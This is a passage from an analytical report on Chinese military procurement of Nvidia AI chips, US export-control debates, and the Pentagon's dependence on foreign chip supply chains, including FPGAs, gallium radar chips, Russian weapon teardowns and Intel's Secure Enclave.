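Military-civil fusion, the policy that BIS cited in its 2023 chip rule, encourages the PLA to buy from civilian companies. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the idea to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to also produce civilian goods. Deng mainly wanted to help the civilian economy. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it a central part of defence policy, partly to make the arms makers compete with civilian firms for contracts. The policy extends well beyond weapons, and Weinstein (2021) described it to a US congressional commission as "a holistic approach to national development". Officials now use the term less in public, but McFaul and colleagues think the goals are the same.

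To find out who sells AI to the PLA, McFaul and colleagues used keyword searches and a language model to collect 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Of the 3,789 organisations that bid, 1,560 won at least one contract. State firms and defence research institutes took 11 of the top 15 places. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won two or more contracts were companies that reported no state ownership. Few of these companies were under US sanctions, and some almost certainly have informal ties to the state.

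Most of the contracts were small. The 2,090 notices that include a price add up to $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. The contracts cover products as varied as language models, virtual-reality training and autonomous vehicles, so the study is much better evidence about the PLA's suppliers than about its chips.

### What the other studies counted

The largest study of the AI chips the Chinese military tries to buy is WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese companies, examined more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them name a specific accelerator. Nvidia's A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. These four account for about 60 per cent of the records that name a specific accelerator.

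Some of those purchases came before the October 2022 controls, and Nvidia could legally sell the A800, a version of the A100 for China, for about a year afterward. The H100 and H800 records from after October 2023 are therefore better evidence that demand continued after the controls began.

The number of records also doesn't show how many chips the military sought, because one record may ask for a single card or a whole cluster. Failed purchases can raise the number of records. According to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026), the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which does research for the PLA's Cyberspace Force, had to relist some of its requests in another form after nobody fulfilled them.

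WireScreen identified 374 companies in the supply network. They range from large listed distributors to one-person firms that exist only to bid for a single blacklisted buyer. Some switched from food trading to chip distribution in a day.

Two further CSET studies examine requests for proposals, which are issued before any contract is awarded. *China’s Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. It focuses on what the PLA wants AI to do and leaves most chip requests for later work. The original notices are no longer online and the study omits references to them, so outsiders can't easily check its examples. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) reports hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and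 2026.

Universities and research institutes, not PLA units, bought the 56 restricted chips that C4ADS found. C4ADS says that most of these institutions have ties to the government and the defence industry. These ties make military use possible, but a university with a defence laboratory could also use the chips for civilian work such as medical research.

| Study | Documents | Period | Main subject |
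|---|---|---|---|
| McFaul and colleagues | 2,857 awards | 2023–24 | Who supplies AI to the PLA |
| Probasco and colleagues | Over 9,000 requests | 2023–24 | What the PLA wants AI to do |
| McFaul and Bresnick | Thousands of requests | 2023–26 | AI models and American chips |
| WireScreen | Over 3,800 records | 2019–25 | Accelerators and their suppliers |
| C4ADS | University and institute contracts | July 2025–January 2026 | Restricted chips |

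### What the buyers wanted the chips for

In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to help model the electromagnetic and infrared characteristics of objects, according to McFaul and Bresnick. This modeling helps predict how an object appears to radar or a heat sensor, which is useful both for finding aircraft and for hiding them. The laboratory planned to use two Chinese language models, one from DeepSeek with 70 billion parameters and a smaller one from Alibaba. At two bytes per parameter, the larger model takes up 140 gigabytes, so it fits in the 160 gigabytes of memory on two H100s. Sixteen are therefore plenty to run or adapt the model, but far too few to train a leading model from scratch.

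In January 2024, a Cyberspace Force unit requested four servers with A100s that could run hashcat, a popular password-cracking program. Hashcat doesn't need AI, but it runs well on graphics processors because it tests huge numbers of guesses in parallel. John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen report, told The New York Times that the unit might also be training an AI system to hack.

University records are often more detailed. Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* describes purchases and rentals by Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on military aircraft and missiles. The university's cybersecurity school rented two servers, each with eight H200s, to fine-tune AI models and train them with reinforcement learning. An institute at the university paid to use at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid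 flow, which is standard work in aircraft design. But the two H200s that the university bought outright in October 2026 were for its management school.

Most of the stated purposes in C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* are also civilian. A state telecoms institute bought four A100s for a communications management platform, and Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s to help operate a container terminal remotely. A buyer can later use a chip for something else, so a stated purpose is weak evidence of either civilian or military use.

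### Requests for Huawei and other domestic products

The PLA also seeks Chinese hardware, and many of the requests that McFaul and Bresnick reviewed require domestic technology. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, analysed several hundred PLA tenders from six months of 2025 and found an increase in contractors claiming to use only domestic hardware, such as Huawei's AI chips. Reuters (2025) could not confirm this shift independently, but it reviewed notices and patents and found that PLA affiliates wanted and used Huawei chips.

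One such contractor is Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company that may work on classified projects. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, the company advertises its domestically made components and mainly uses Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend accelerators.

A request for a "domestic" server doesn't always mean domestic chips. WireScreen found that military units often tried to put Nvidia accelerators inside servers from approved Chinese brands such as Sugon and Inspur, so counting domestic-brand tenders overstates the move to Chinese chips. The military has clearly begun to switch, but no published study gives the Chinese share of the accelerators in PLA requests year by year, so the extent of the switch is unclear.

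### Whether the chips arrived

WireScreen and The Wire China interpret the same records differently. WireScreen says in its announcement that the PLA "has been acquiring" the chips, and *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) also describes continued acquisition. Costello told The New York Times that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. The Wire China concludes only that PLA units kept seeking the chips, because the records don't show whether restricted items reached those units. The New York Times likewise reports that the records document suppliers' agreements to deliver, not the final deliveries.

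The Wire China is right that the documents cannot prove the equipment was delivered. WireScreen (2026) took a similar position four weeks later in a study of Tsinghua University, a leading Beijing institution with defence ties. The study identified 54 procurements of advanced AI hardware over seven months but drew no conclusion about whether the equipment arrived.

It is still unlikely that most of the awarded contracts went unfulfilled. Reuters reports that Chinese law requires public buyers to verify that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce the winner. Suppliers also have a reason to deliver, since a successful public contract can lead to more profitable ones that the PLA doesn't advertise. Restricted chips are certainly on sale in China, given the scale of smuggling.

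The case of Sitonholy, a company in Tianjin, shows the usual limits of the evidence. In 2022 Sitonholy, then a top-tier Nvidia partner, won a contract worth about $117,000 to supply accelerators to a Cyberspace Force unit in Guangdong. The Wire China could not establish whether the company delivered them. Two years later the US Commerce Department sanctioned Sitonholy for acquiring American goods to support the PLA's modernisation. The sanction makes delivery more likely, but it may have been based on other sales. Nvidia says it has done no business with Sitonholy for several years.

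Requests that never led to an award are much weaker evidence than awards, and the studies don't always distinguish between the two. C4ADS describes its 56 chips as procured, but one of its published examples, the Shanghai Maritime University order, was still a tender without a winner.

Even an award can be hard to interpret. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) describes a winning bid of 148,500 yuan (about $22,000) for "one batch" of Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics cards and DGX Spark desktop computers. The notice doesn't give the quantity of each, or specify whether the cards were the restricted version or one that Nvidia made for China. Since the centre is on the Entity List, it should not have received either version without a licence. But the price would cover only a handful of machines, so the award is better evidence of weak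 enforcement than of a serious gain in computing power.

### How many chips the records account for

Most of the documented orders are small. *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims* (Thubron) summarises a Bloomberg review that found more than 25 universities and laboratories with military links using or seeking older Nvidia chips. Many of their records involve a single eight-chip server or rented computing time.

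The largest contract in WireScreen's data is for a cluster of 474 computers, which the National University of Defense Technology ordered from the distributor Digital China for about $55 million. If each computer had eight accelerators, the cluster would contain about 3,800. A rough estimate for the rest is about 2,600 chips, assuming that each of the 322 records naming an A100, A800, H100 or H800 represents one eight-chip server and that every server arrived. Nvidia sold 2.2 million accelerator cards in China in 2025, so each figure is less than 0.2 per cent of those sales.

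Comparing dollar values leads to a similar conclusion. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) reports that a Reuters review found Chinese computing projects worth more than $3 billion that use restricted Nvidia chips. That is more than 50 times the value of the Digital China contract.

Renting makes the military's share harder to measure. Northwestern Polytechnical rented eight H200s for seven months for 441,700 yuan, or about 11 yuan per chip-hour. When it bought H200s, it paid about 437,000 yuan each, so the whole rental cost about as much as one chip. The PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force awarded a 20-million-yuan contract for computing time to Paratera, a commercial provider. At 10 yuan per chip-hour, a price in one of the university notices, that would pay for about 230 accelerators running all year. Rented chips stay in a commercial data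 centre, where customs officers and export inspectors would see only a civilian owner.

All these figures leave out classified purchases, which could be much larger and might involve different chips. The PLA uses public notices partly to find new suppliers, and many of the requests are for small projects due within three to six months. Probasco and colleagues found none for a major weapons system. A secret targeting network would presumably face stricter rules against foreign hardware than a university laboratory does. The PLA may therefore have more accelerators, and depend less on Nvidia, than public records indicate.

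### The case for limiting China's total supply

McFaul and Bresnick conclude that the United States should restrict the computing power available to China as a whole, including to civilian buyers. They write that PLA units can benefit from American chips either by getting the chips themselves or by using AI models that civilian companies trained on them.

The argument about direct purchases is that blacklists fail, and that if officials can't separate civilian buyers from military ones, they can only limit what both receive. A seller can refuse a known PLA unit, but it will struggle to identify a new shell company or a data centre that rents computing time to the military. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found that at least 23 of the more than 120 Chinese companies on Nvidia's partner list had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations blacklisted for military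 ties. The records don't show that every deal included Nvidia products, and Nvidia says that joining the list doesn't mean a company receives any.

But limiting total supply is a poor way to keep a few thousand chips from an army. Suppose China had 2 million accelerators and the PLA wanted 10,000. If the United States removed 90% of them, 200,000 would remain, and the PLA could still get its 10,000 by paying more or by having the government give it priority. Civilian buyers would bear nearly all of the shortage. Similarly, some laboratories went without helium in 2026 because chipmakers outbid them.

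The argument that a chip shortage would delay the PLA's access to better AI models is more persuasive. In August 2025 a PLA unit requested a system that would use a DeepSeek model for translation, flight-path analysis and image comparison, and another request involved using DeepSeek to command a group of unmanned vehicles. Training a leading model takes far more chips than running one, so a national shortage would slow the companies that supply these models, and the PLA would have to wait longer for better ones. But it could keep using the models it already has. Chinese developers have also reportedly trained models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation, and chip limits would do less to prevent that.

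Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, supports strict controls but concedes that some military AI, especially for recognising objects in images, doesn't need advanced chips. Bresnick calls the controls a delaying tactic that gives the Pentagon time. The evidence supports this better than the stronger claim that controls will keep AI from the PLA.

CSET researchers used to be more doubtful about a broad ban. In an earlier study of 24 PLA and defence-industry contracts from 2020, they found that the military was ordering American-designed AI chips despite tighter controls. They warned that either a limited crackdown on suppliers or an embargo on AI chips for China could be counterproductive.

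### The case that the PLA can manage without Nvidia

Nvidia denies that the PLA relies on its products. Its spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on networks of 100,000 chips or more, and that China has enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare". According to Reuters, Nvidia has also argued that restricted chips would be a "nonstarter" for military use because they come without support, software or maintenance. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that, for security reasons, the PLA could not rely on American chips.

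Nvidia is probably right that domestic chips could meet much of the PLA's need. In 2025, Chinese vendors sold hundreds of times as many chips as the public military records account for. "Millions to spare" is an exaggeration because civilian customers want those chips too, although the military could get priority.

The comparison with networks of 100,000 chips is misleading because leading AI developers need networks that size, while the PLA's requests mostly involve running or adapting existing models or doing simulations, for which one server may be enough. Nvidia also told The Wire China that the dispute was about "a few dozen second-hand GPUs". The sixteen H100s and the four hashcat servers, at eight chips per server, would alone come to 48 chips, so that figure is too low unless nearly all the contracts failed.

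Lack of official support is a drawback for a weapon that must work for decades, but much less of one for a research server. A growing number of businesses in China repair restricted Nvidia chips, as Thubron notes, and a military unit that rents computing time leaves maintenance to the data centre.

Nvidia's argument also doesn't explain why PLA units kept asking for its chips through several rounds of controls. One likely reason is familiar software, because researchers would have to adapt and retest programs written for Nvidia chips before using them on an Ascend. Another likely reason is that Nvidia's chips perform better. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, found in its November 2026 annual report that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips still trailed Nvidia's and AMD's.

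Even if the PLA bought no more Nvidia chips, it would still benefit from civilian models trained on them. That benefit should shrink if Chinese developers move their training to domestic chips. Bresnick notes that one developer, Zhipu AI, has already released a model trained on domestic chips.

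## Audits and weapon teardowns: where military chips are made

In the early 1960s the US government was the only customer for integrated circuits, or chips. The Pentagon now accounts for at most 1 per cent of world chip demand, and its weapons contain chips from Taiwanese foundries that serve mainly civilian customers. American auditors have found that the Pentagon usually doesn't know which factories made those chips. The evidence about Russian weapons is more direct, because investigators in Ukraine can take captured ones apart.

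### From main customer to minor one

FedTech's *How government helped spur microchip industry* (2018) traces the mass production of chips to two government decisions. In 1962 NASA chose integrated circuits for the Apollo guidance computer, and the US Air Force soon chose them for its Minuteman II nuclear missile. According to Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965), many of the chips cost more than $100, which few civilian manufacturers could justify. Rocket designers could justify the price because the chips saved weight and power. IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, adds that chipmakers used the military's premium prices to advance the technology.

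The government's exact share of that early market is uncertain. FAB's *Foundations*, an anonymous online history, gives the combined share of NASA and the Pentagon as about 100 per cent in 1962, 72 per cent in 1965 and 42 per cent in 1972. These figures are more plausible than a claim, repeated by FedTech, that NASA alone bought 60 per cent of American integrated circuits by the mid-1960s. The Apollo chips cost $20 to $30 each, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, so the 100,000 that Fairchild shipped for Apollo in 1964 would have cost $2–3 million, when the industry's sales were $40 million. The 60 per cent figure probably belongs to an earlier year.

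Modern estimates of the Pentagon's share of the chip market differ by a factor of ten. IDA put it at just under 1 per cent in 2017, or about $3 billion of a $333 billion market. A Department of Defense budget document from about the same time puts it below 0.1 per cent, or at most $333 million. GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (2025), an audit for Congress, found that the Pentagon bought $1.3 billion of microcircuits in five years, or about $260 million a year. That is close to the lower estimate, which suggests that the lower estimate covers only chips the Pentagon buys directly, while IDA's also includes chips inside equipment it buys from contractors.

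Bean and Kuehn, in *The U.S. Defense Industry Still Faces a Chip Challenge*, cite a wider range for defence and aerospace chips in 2023, $6.84 billion to $25 billion. That would be 1.3 to 4.7 per cent of all chip sales, but the range is worldwide and presumably includes chips for civil airliners.

### Commercial parts and trusted factories

The Pentagon first tried to keep its lead by paying for research. Its largest chip programme of the 1980s aimed to produce circuits far better than any then in laboratories, but it brought no major advances, according to *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025). In 1990 the National Security Agency opened a chip plant for defence needs, which National Semiconductor ran.

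In 1994 Defence Secretary William Perry told the armed forces to buy commercial parts wherever they could instead of writing military specifications. This gave weapons makers cheaper and newer chips, but tied them to a civilian industry that was moving to Asia. The American share of world chip manufacturing fell from 37 per cent in 1990 to 12 per cent, according to the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024).

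The Trusted Foundry programme began in 2004 as an attempt to keep a secure domestic source of chips. The Pentagon accredits factories that can protect a design from theft or tampering. IBM became the sole foundry under a ten-year contract. In 2014 it decided to sell its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, whose main investor was the government of Abu Dhabi, and the Pentagon had to transfer the contract to GlobalFoundries' American arm. Four years later GlobalFoundries stopped pursuing nodes below 12 nm, and the programme lost access to the most advanced chips. The Pentagon's business was too small to change either company's decision.

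Sources disagree about how advanced the programme's chips were by then. Blessing gives 12 nm as the limit, while the National Academies give 90 nm as the most advanced node the programme supported around 2018. The figures may differ because GlobalFoundries could make more advanced chips than the programme had approved for secure production. Both fall short of the Pentagon's definition of leading-edge, which is 7 nm and below, according to another IDA study.

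The strictest rules apply to custom chips. Since 2012 the Pentagon has required chips designed for a specific military use to be made at a trusted foundry, but contractors can still buy standard commercial chips from ordinary suppliers. A weapon can therefore contain a custom chip from a trusted American foundry and dozens of standard chips from plants that no American official has inspected.

In 2025 the Pentagon issued an instruction that puts more weight on evidence about the chip itself, especially where no trusted factory is available. This makes room for newer commercial chips, and the National Academies favour work on this approach. The drawback is that a small malicious change is very hard to find among billions of transistors. However, a trusted factory also offers little protection if it can't make the chip a weapon needs.

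### What the National Academies found

Congress asked the National Academies to examine America's competitive position in chips, the Pentagon's particular difficulties, how public-private partnerships could strengthen manufacturing, and which policies would speed up new technology. Their central finding about foreign dependence is that military AI needs very large numbers of the most advanced commercial chips, most of which are made abroad in foreign-owned factories.

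The National Academies add that current policies prevent the Pentagon from using such chips because of this origin. That seems too broad, because Bean and Kuehn name two Taiwanese companies, TSMC and UMC, among the main foundries for chips in the F-35 fighter. The claim better describes the rules for custom chips.

The Pentagon's purchases are small and varied, which makes custom chips expensive. A modern chip can cost up to $1 billion to develop. At that price, development adds $10 to the cost of each chip if a phone company spreads it over 100 million chips, but $10,000 if the Pentagon spreads it over 100,000. The National Academies argue that even free manufacturing in a modern factory would not solve this problem, because the chips are so difficult to design.

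They recommend that the Pentagon become a "fast follower" that adopts commercial technology as soon as it is available and puts it into weapons before any other military does. This would require simpler purchasing rules and a greater tolerance for risk. Some leading chipmakers now avoid Pentagon contracts because of the paperwork, security requirements and export restrictions.

### What the Pentagon cannot see

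GAO examined federal purchasing data from the 2020 to 2024 financial years and the Pentagon's attempts to learn more about its suppliers. The data list the United States as the place of manufacture for about 95 per cent of the Pentagon's spending on goods and nearly all of its spending on microcircuits, but these figures are less reassuring than they first appear.

But the database records only the origin of the finished product. A product assembled in the United States generally counts as American if American components make up more than 65 per cent of its component costs, and an off-the-shelf commercial product doesn't have to pass that test. A radio can therefore count as American even if every chip in it comes from Taiwan. The database lists 114 of 115 F-35 contracts as American in origin, yet Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's manufacturer, found Chinese magnets in some of the jets.

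The Pentagon estimates that 88 per cent of all microelectronics production and 98 per cent of assembly, packaging and testing take place outside the United States. These figures cover the whole industry, so they don't show how much of the military's supply is foreign. The foreign share could well be lower for the chips the Pentagon buys directly, because more than $400 million of the $1.3 billion it spent on them went to accredited American suppliers for one type of microcircuit. There is much less reason to expect the foreign share of standard chips inside weapons to differ from the industry's.

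The Pentagon knows less about its suppliers at each tier down the supply chain. A prime contractor such as Lockheed Martin buys a radar from a first-tier supplier, which buys circuit boards from a second-tier supplier, and the chips and raw materials come from further down. By April 2025, after five years of work, a Pentagon project had identified the countries of origin of first- and second-tier suppliers for 30,000 of about 40,000 F-35 parts, but of less than 10 per cent of all the suppliers that provide components and raw materials for those parts.

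A second project covers 732 weapon systems and programmes but rarely goes below the second tier of suppliers. Its data on the MQ-9 Reaper drone showed mostly American suppliers and some European ones. A deeper study of the same drone found Chinese suppliers in lower tiers. Commercial software for tracing suppliers is of limited help. The Air Force found three such products to be 60 to 70 per cent accurate.

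Suppliers have good reasons to withhold information. When the Defense Logistics Agency asked 63 of them for information, 22 refused or didn't reply, and only five had given complete answers by the time of the audit. Contracts don't require disclosure, and suppliers worry about revealing trade secrets. They may also lose money if they report a problem. An official told GAO that the discovery of Chinese magnets stopped F-35 production for six months and that the Pentagon suspended payments in the meantime.

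Pentagon officials disagree about whether to make disclosure compulsory. Some think it would cost little, because suppliers already track parts in their inventory software. Others expect large price increases and doubt that a contract clause would make companies report problems. GAO recommended testing such clauses, and the Pentagon agreed. New contracts would be the best place to start, as a Pentagon advisory board has suggested, because suppliers can include the cost of the work in their bids. Some protection for companies that report problems would probably matter as much as the clause itself.

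### An FPGA's route into a missile

Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) are chips used in both civilian products and weapons. Most chips have fixed circuits, but a buyer can rearrange an FPGA's circuits by loading code called gateware. This suits armed forces, which need many specialised circuits in small numbers. According to the Atlantic Council's *To secure reprogrammable chips, the US must address supply chain risks*, the F-35 and the Javelin anti-tank missile depend on FPGAs, particularly for guidance and control. Volvo cars and Microsoft's data centres also depend on FPGAs.

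Contractors rarely disclose the route of a particular chip, but a typical one is:

1. An American company such as AMD designs a general-purpose FPGA, mainly for civilian customers.
2. A foundry such as TSMC or UMC makes it, usually on a 16–28 nm node. This takes DUV lithography but not EUV.
3. A packaging company, also usually abroad, puts each die in a package and tests it. Military versions have to work over a wider range of temperatures than consumer chips.
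4. The missile's electronics supplier solders the chip to a board and loads the gateware that turns it into, for example, an image processor for the missile's seeker.
5. The supplier tests the board under heat, cold, shock and vibration, and the missile maker tests the whole guidance system. The military then approves that exact configuration.

Up to the fourth step, the chip could just as easily go into a car. By the end of the fifth, replacing it is slow and expensive, because a rival FPGA needs new gateware, probably a new board, and new tests. The weapon then depends on a part that the chipmaker may want to discontinue. Companies often keep making FPGAs for 20 years or more, longer than most chips, but a fighter can stay in service for twice as long. In 2018 the US Navy ordered a supply of FPGAs for the F-35 and other aircraft because the chips' source was disappearing.

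Using a standard FPGA gives some protection against spying, because TSMC doesn't need to know that a chip will go into a missile and never sees the gateware. It also makes it hard for a saboteur to target one weapon. But a saboteur could still alter the chip's hardware, and the Atlantic Council finds few barriers to doing so during manufacturing and packaging.

FPGA sales are about $10 billion a year, which is 1.4 per cent of the chip market (the Atlantic Council's figure of 0.02 per cent is an arithmetic error). The Atlantic Council thinks this makes FPGAs an attractive target if Beijing ever gains enough influence over Asian chipmakers to restrict their exports. Blocking these exports would cost Asian economies little because the market is so small, but it could seriously harm American weapons production.

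### Radar chips made with gallium

Radar is one area where the Pentagon still shapes the technology. A modern radar antenna has hundreds or thousands of small transmitters and receivers, whose amplifiers use gallium arsenide or gallium nitride instead of silicon. Gallium nitride can handle higher voltages and more heat, so a radar of the same size can send a stronger signal. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began supporting such materials in 1987 and started a programme for gallium nitride and similar materials in 2001. Gallium arsenide and gallium nitride later came into wide civilian use too, in products such as phones and mobile base stations.

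The factories are small enough for defence orders to sustain. According to the National Academies, their production lines typically use six-inch wafers, which have a quarter of the area of the 300 mm wafers in leading silicon fabs. Shephard Media's *BAE Systems receives funding as part of US drive* describes BAE Systems' plant in New Hampshire as one of the few American defence foundries for both materials. NIST reported that the Commerce Department planned to give the plant about $35 million to replace old tools and quadruple its output of chips for the F-35 and other programmes. BAE Systems (2025) reported in August that the modernisation would greatly increase capacity and shorten delivery times.

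Building more American factories doesn't end the dependence on China for gallium, which China still bars American military users from buying. But the quantities needed are tiny. A six-inch gallium arsenide wafer of standard thickness contains about 30 grams of gallium, so 10,000 wafers contain about 300 kilograms, compared with world production of 909 tonnes a year. Growing and slicing the crystals wastes a good deal more, but a gallium nitride chip needs much less because the gallium nitride is only a thin film on a base of another material. The Pentagon could therefore stockpile several years' supply for radar at little cost.

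The Atlantic Council also calls gallium an essential input for FPGAs. That is doubtful because FPGAs are silicon chips. Losing gallium would hurt an F-35's radar far more than its FPGAs.

### Chips in Russian weapons

In 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, published *Silicon Lifeline*, a study of 27 Russian weapons and other military systems. It found at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component. Most came from American companies, especially Texas Instruments and Analog Devices. At least 80 kinds were subject to US export controls, which implies that Russia could have bought most of the others with little difficulty before the invasion of Ukraine.

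The Kyiv School of Economics and an international group of sanctions experts examined 58 pieces of Russian equipment in 2023 and counted 1,057 foreign components. Nearly half were microchips and processors, and about two-thirds came from companies headquartered in the United States. By early 2024 their count had reached about 2,800 components. Many of the American-branded chips could still have come from Asian foundries and packaging plants.

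Most of the parts are ordinary, such as the kinds of signal processors, memory, power regulators, FPGAs and satellite navigation receivers used in factory equipment, cars and telephone networks. Many are mature chips, partly because Russian engineers designed the weapons years ago and, like American engineers, avoid changing parts that work.

Controls on AI accelerators don't affect such chips. A signal processor that does 10 billion 32-bit operations a second has a total processing performance (TPP) of 0.32 (0.01 trillion operations a second × 32 bits). The American controls can apply to data-centre chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more, which is 5,000 times as high. Separate sanctions have banned sales of nearly all chips to Russia since 2022, and the United States and its allies have listed 50 categories of goods that Russia most needs for its weapons. The Kyiv School of Economics estimates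 that Russia's imports of these goods in the first ten months of 2023 were only about 10 per cent below their level before the invasion.

These controls are hard to enforce because mature chips are light and come from many makers and thousands of distributors. If a missile uses 100 chips weighing a gram each, the chips for 1,000 missiles weigh 100 kilograms. A smuggler can move that much without a shipping container, and a distributor in Hong Kong or Turkey can mix the order with civilian ones. Mature chips fail the first condition of the chokepoint test because they have too many suppliers.

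Some Russian weapons use AI chips. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and cameras. It can help a drone recognise targets when jamming cuts the link to its operator. Even the most powerful Jetson Orin falls below the TPP thresholds for data-centre chips, so stricter limits on H200s would not keep Jetsons out of drones.

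The teardown counts treat a cheap voltage regulator and a guidance processor as one component each, and they don't show which parts Russia could replace. Chinese components have reportedly become more common in later Russian drones, so at least some of the Western parts were not essential. The weapons were captured on the battlefield, so they provide little evidence about the electronics in Russia's nuclear forces.

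### What military and AI production share

As the table shows, military chips and AI accelerators overlap mostly in the factories that make them and the supplies those factories use. The table leaves out accelerators that armed forces buy for their own data centres, which share their entire supply chain with civilian ones.

| Step | AI accelerators | Chips in weapons | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
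| Tools | EUV and DUV lithography, etching, deposition, inspection | Mostly DUV and older lithography, with similar other tools | Large, except for EUV |
| Gases and chemicals | Helium, photoresist and hundreds of others | Many of the same | Large |
| Wafers | 300 mm silicon | 300 mm and smaller silicon; six-inch wafers for radar | Partial |
| Gallium | Not in the processor | Radar and electronic warfare | Small |
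| Foundries | TSMC's newest nodes | Older nodes at TSMC, UMC and GlobalFoundries; small defence plants | Some of the same companies, mostly different lines |
| Packaging | CoWoS and similar methods | Mostly conventional packages, some of them ceramic | Some of the same companies and countries |
| HBM | Essential | Rare | Very small |
| Radiation-hardened chips | Not used | Satellites, missiles and nuclear weapons | None |
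| Decades-old chips | Not used | Older aircraft and missiles | None |

Radiation-hardened chips have special circuits or materials that keep them working when exposed to radiation in space or near a nuclear explosion. Bean and Kuehn note that some American weapons use decades-old chips, older than those in an 8-bit Nintendo console. These chips still work, but the armed forces may be the only customers left.

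Whether a disruption hurts weapons makers, AI companies or both depends on where in the supply chain it occurs. Losing EUV machines would hurt Nvidia long before it affected a missile factory. A long blockade of Taiwan would hurt both industries, since it would cut off FPGAs as well as accelerators. Closing the only factory that makes a radiation-hardened chip would have no noticeable effect on AI companies.

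### Whether AI demand crowds out defence orders

Aviation Week's *How Aerospace Can Improve Its Supply Of Semiconductors* places defence buyers at the tail end of a long and fragile supply chain because they account for so little of the demand. The boom in AI chips could make them an even lower priority, since a foundry earns more from a large order for accelerators than from a small one for fighter parts.

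The Atlantic Council nevertheless thinks manufacturers are unlikely to abandon FPGAs for more profitable chips, because many buyers, including the military, would pay more for FPGAs. These buyers could afford higher prices, as chipmakers could for helium. If a $200,000 missile contained a $500 FPGA, a tenfold rise in the FPGA's price would add only about 2 per cent to the missile's cost.

Chips for weapons and AI accelerators are mostly made on different production lines. An FPGA made on a 28 nm node doesn't compete with Nvidia for TSMC's 3 nm capacity. The US government can use the Defense Production Act to put military work first for orders placed in the United States, but the law doesn't bind a foundry in Taiwan.

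Paying more is less effective when a manufacturer wants to close a whole line. A foundry can't keep an old process running for a few wafers a year, and memory makers that convert capacity to HBM have a reason to retire older memory chips sooner. Paying more also doesn't increase the number of engineers available. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* points out that small military orders give leading chipmakers little reason to design for defence requirements, and they have even less reason when AI companies want all of their engineers' time.

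Civilian demand is most likely to crowd out new military designs that need leading-edge logic or advanced packaging. Rojas (2026), in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*, reports that AI chip capacity is tight across the industry and that some customers are looking beyond TSMC. They can go to Intel, which is also the Pentagon's main hope for advanced chips. Intel cancelled factories in three countries and then ran out of capacity, according to James (2026), in *Intel's fab roadmap examined*. More civilian orders could leave Intel with less capacity for the Pentagon, but for now the greater danger seems to be that Intel could leave the foundry business without them.

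### Intel's Secure Enclave

The Pentagon's most ambitious remedy is Secure Enclave, a programme worth up to $3 billion for making advanced military chips at Intel. *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply* (Albon, 2024) describes it as a complete production capability for military requirements within commercial factories. It is meant to avoid the expense of a separate military fab. The Pentagon could hardly afford one, since its largest chip programme had a budget of only about $1 billion in 2024, according to CSIS.

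An earlier programme, RAMP-C, paid companies to try Intel's 18A process, its most advanced at the time. Intel announced in July 2026 that RAMP-C was complete and that defence companies had produced and tested early prototypes. Participants included Boeing, Northrop Grumman, Nvidia and Microsoft, but Intel named no customer for full production, as Tom's Hardware's *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others* points out. Secrecy could explain the omission for military chips, but less easily for commercial ones. A working prototype is also still some way from passing a weapon's qualification tests.

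Intel's commercial prospects have improved since then. On 18 November its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said that the first outside customer had signed up for 18A and that the yield was 70 per cent. Intel later said the customer would use 18A-P, a variant of the process. It hasn't disclosed the customer or the size of the order. Tan didn't say which chip or measure the yield figure referred to, and 70 per cent could be excellent or mediocre depending on the die size.

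Intel's foundry business remains weak, with $293 million of revenue from outside customers and an operating loss of $2.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026. The Pentagon previously relied on a single company, IBM, which sold its factories when they no longer suited its business. A similar exit is less likely this time, because the US government took a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel in 2025. The National Academies want incentives that guarantee access to at least one leading-edge American foundry for 10 to 20 years, which is much longer than Intel's current orders can ensure.

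Secure Enclave will mainly help new weapons, because an FPGA made on a 28 nm node can't move to 18A without being redesigned and retested. TSMC's factory in Arizona has the same limitation, since it makes advanced chips, not the older ones used in most weapons. Bean and Kuehn say the factory substantially reduces the risk for the F-35, but this will be true only for parts that contractors redesign.

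### Older chips and other remedies

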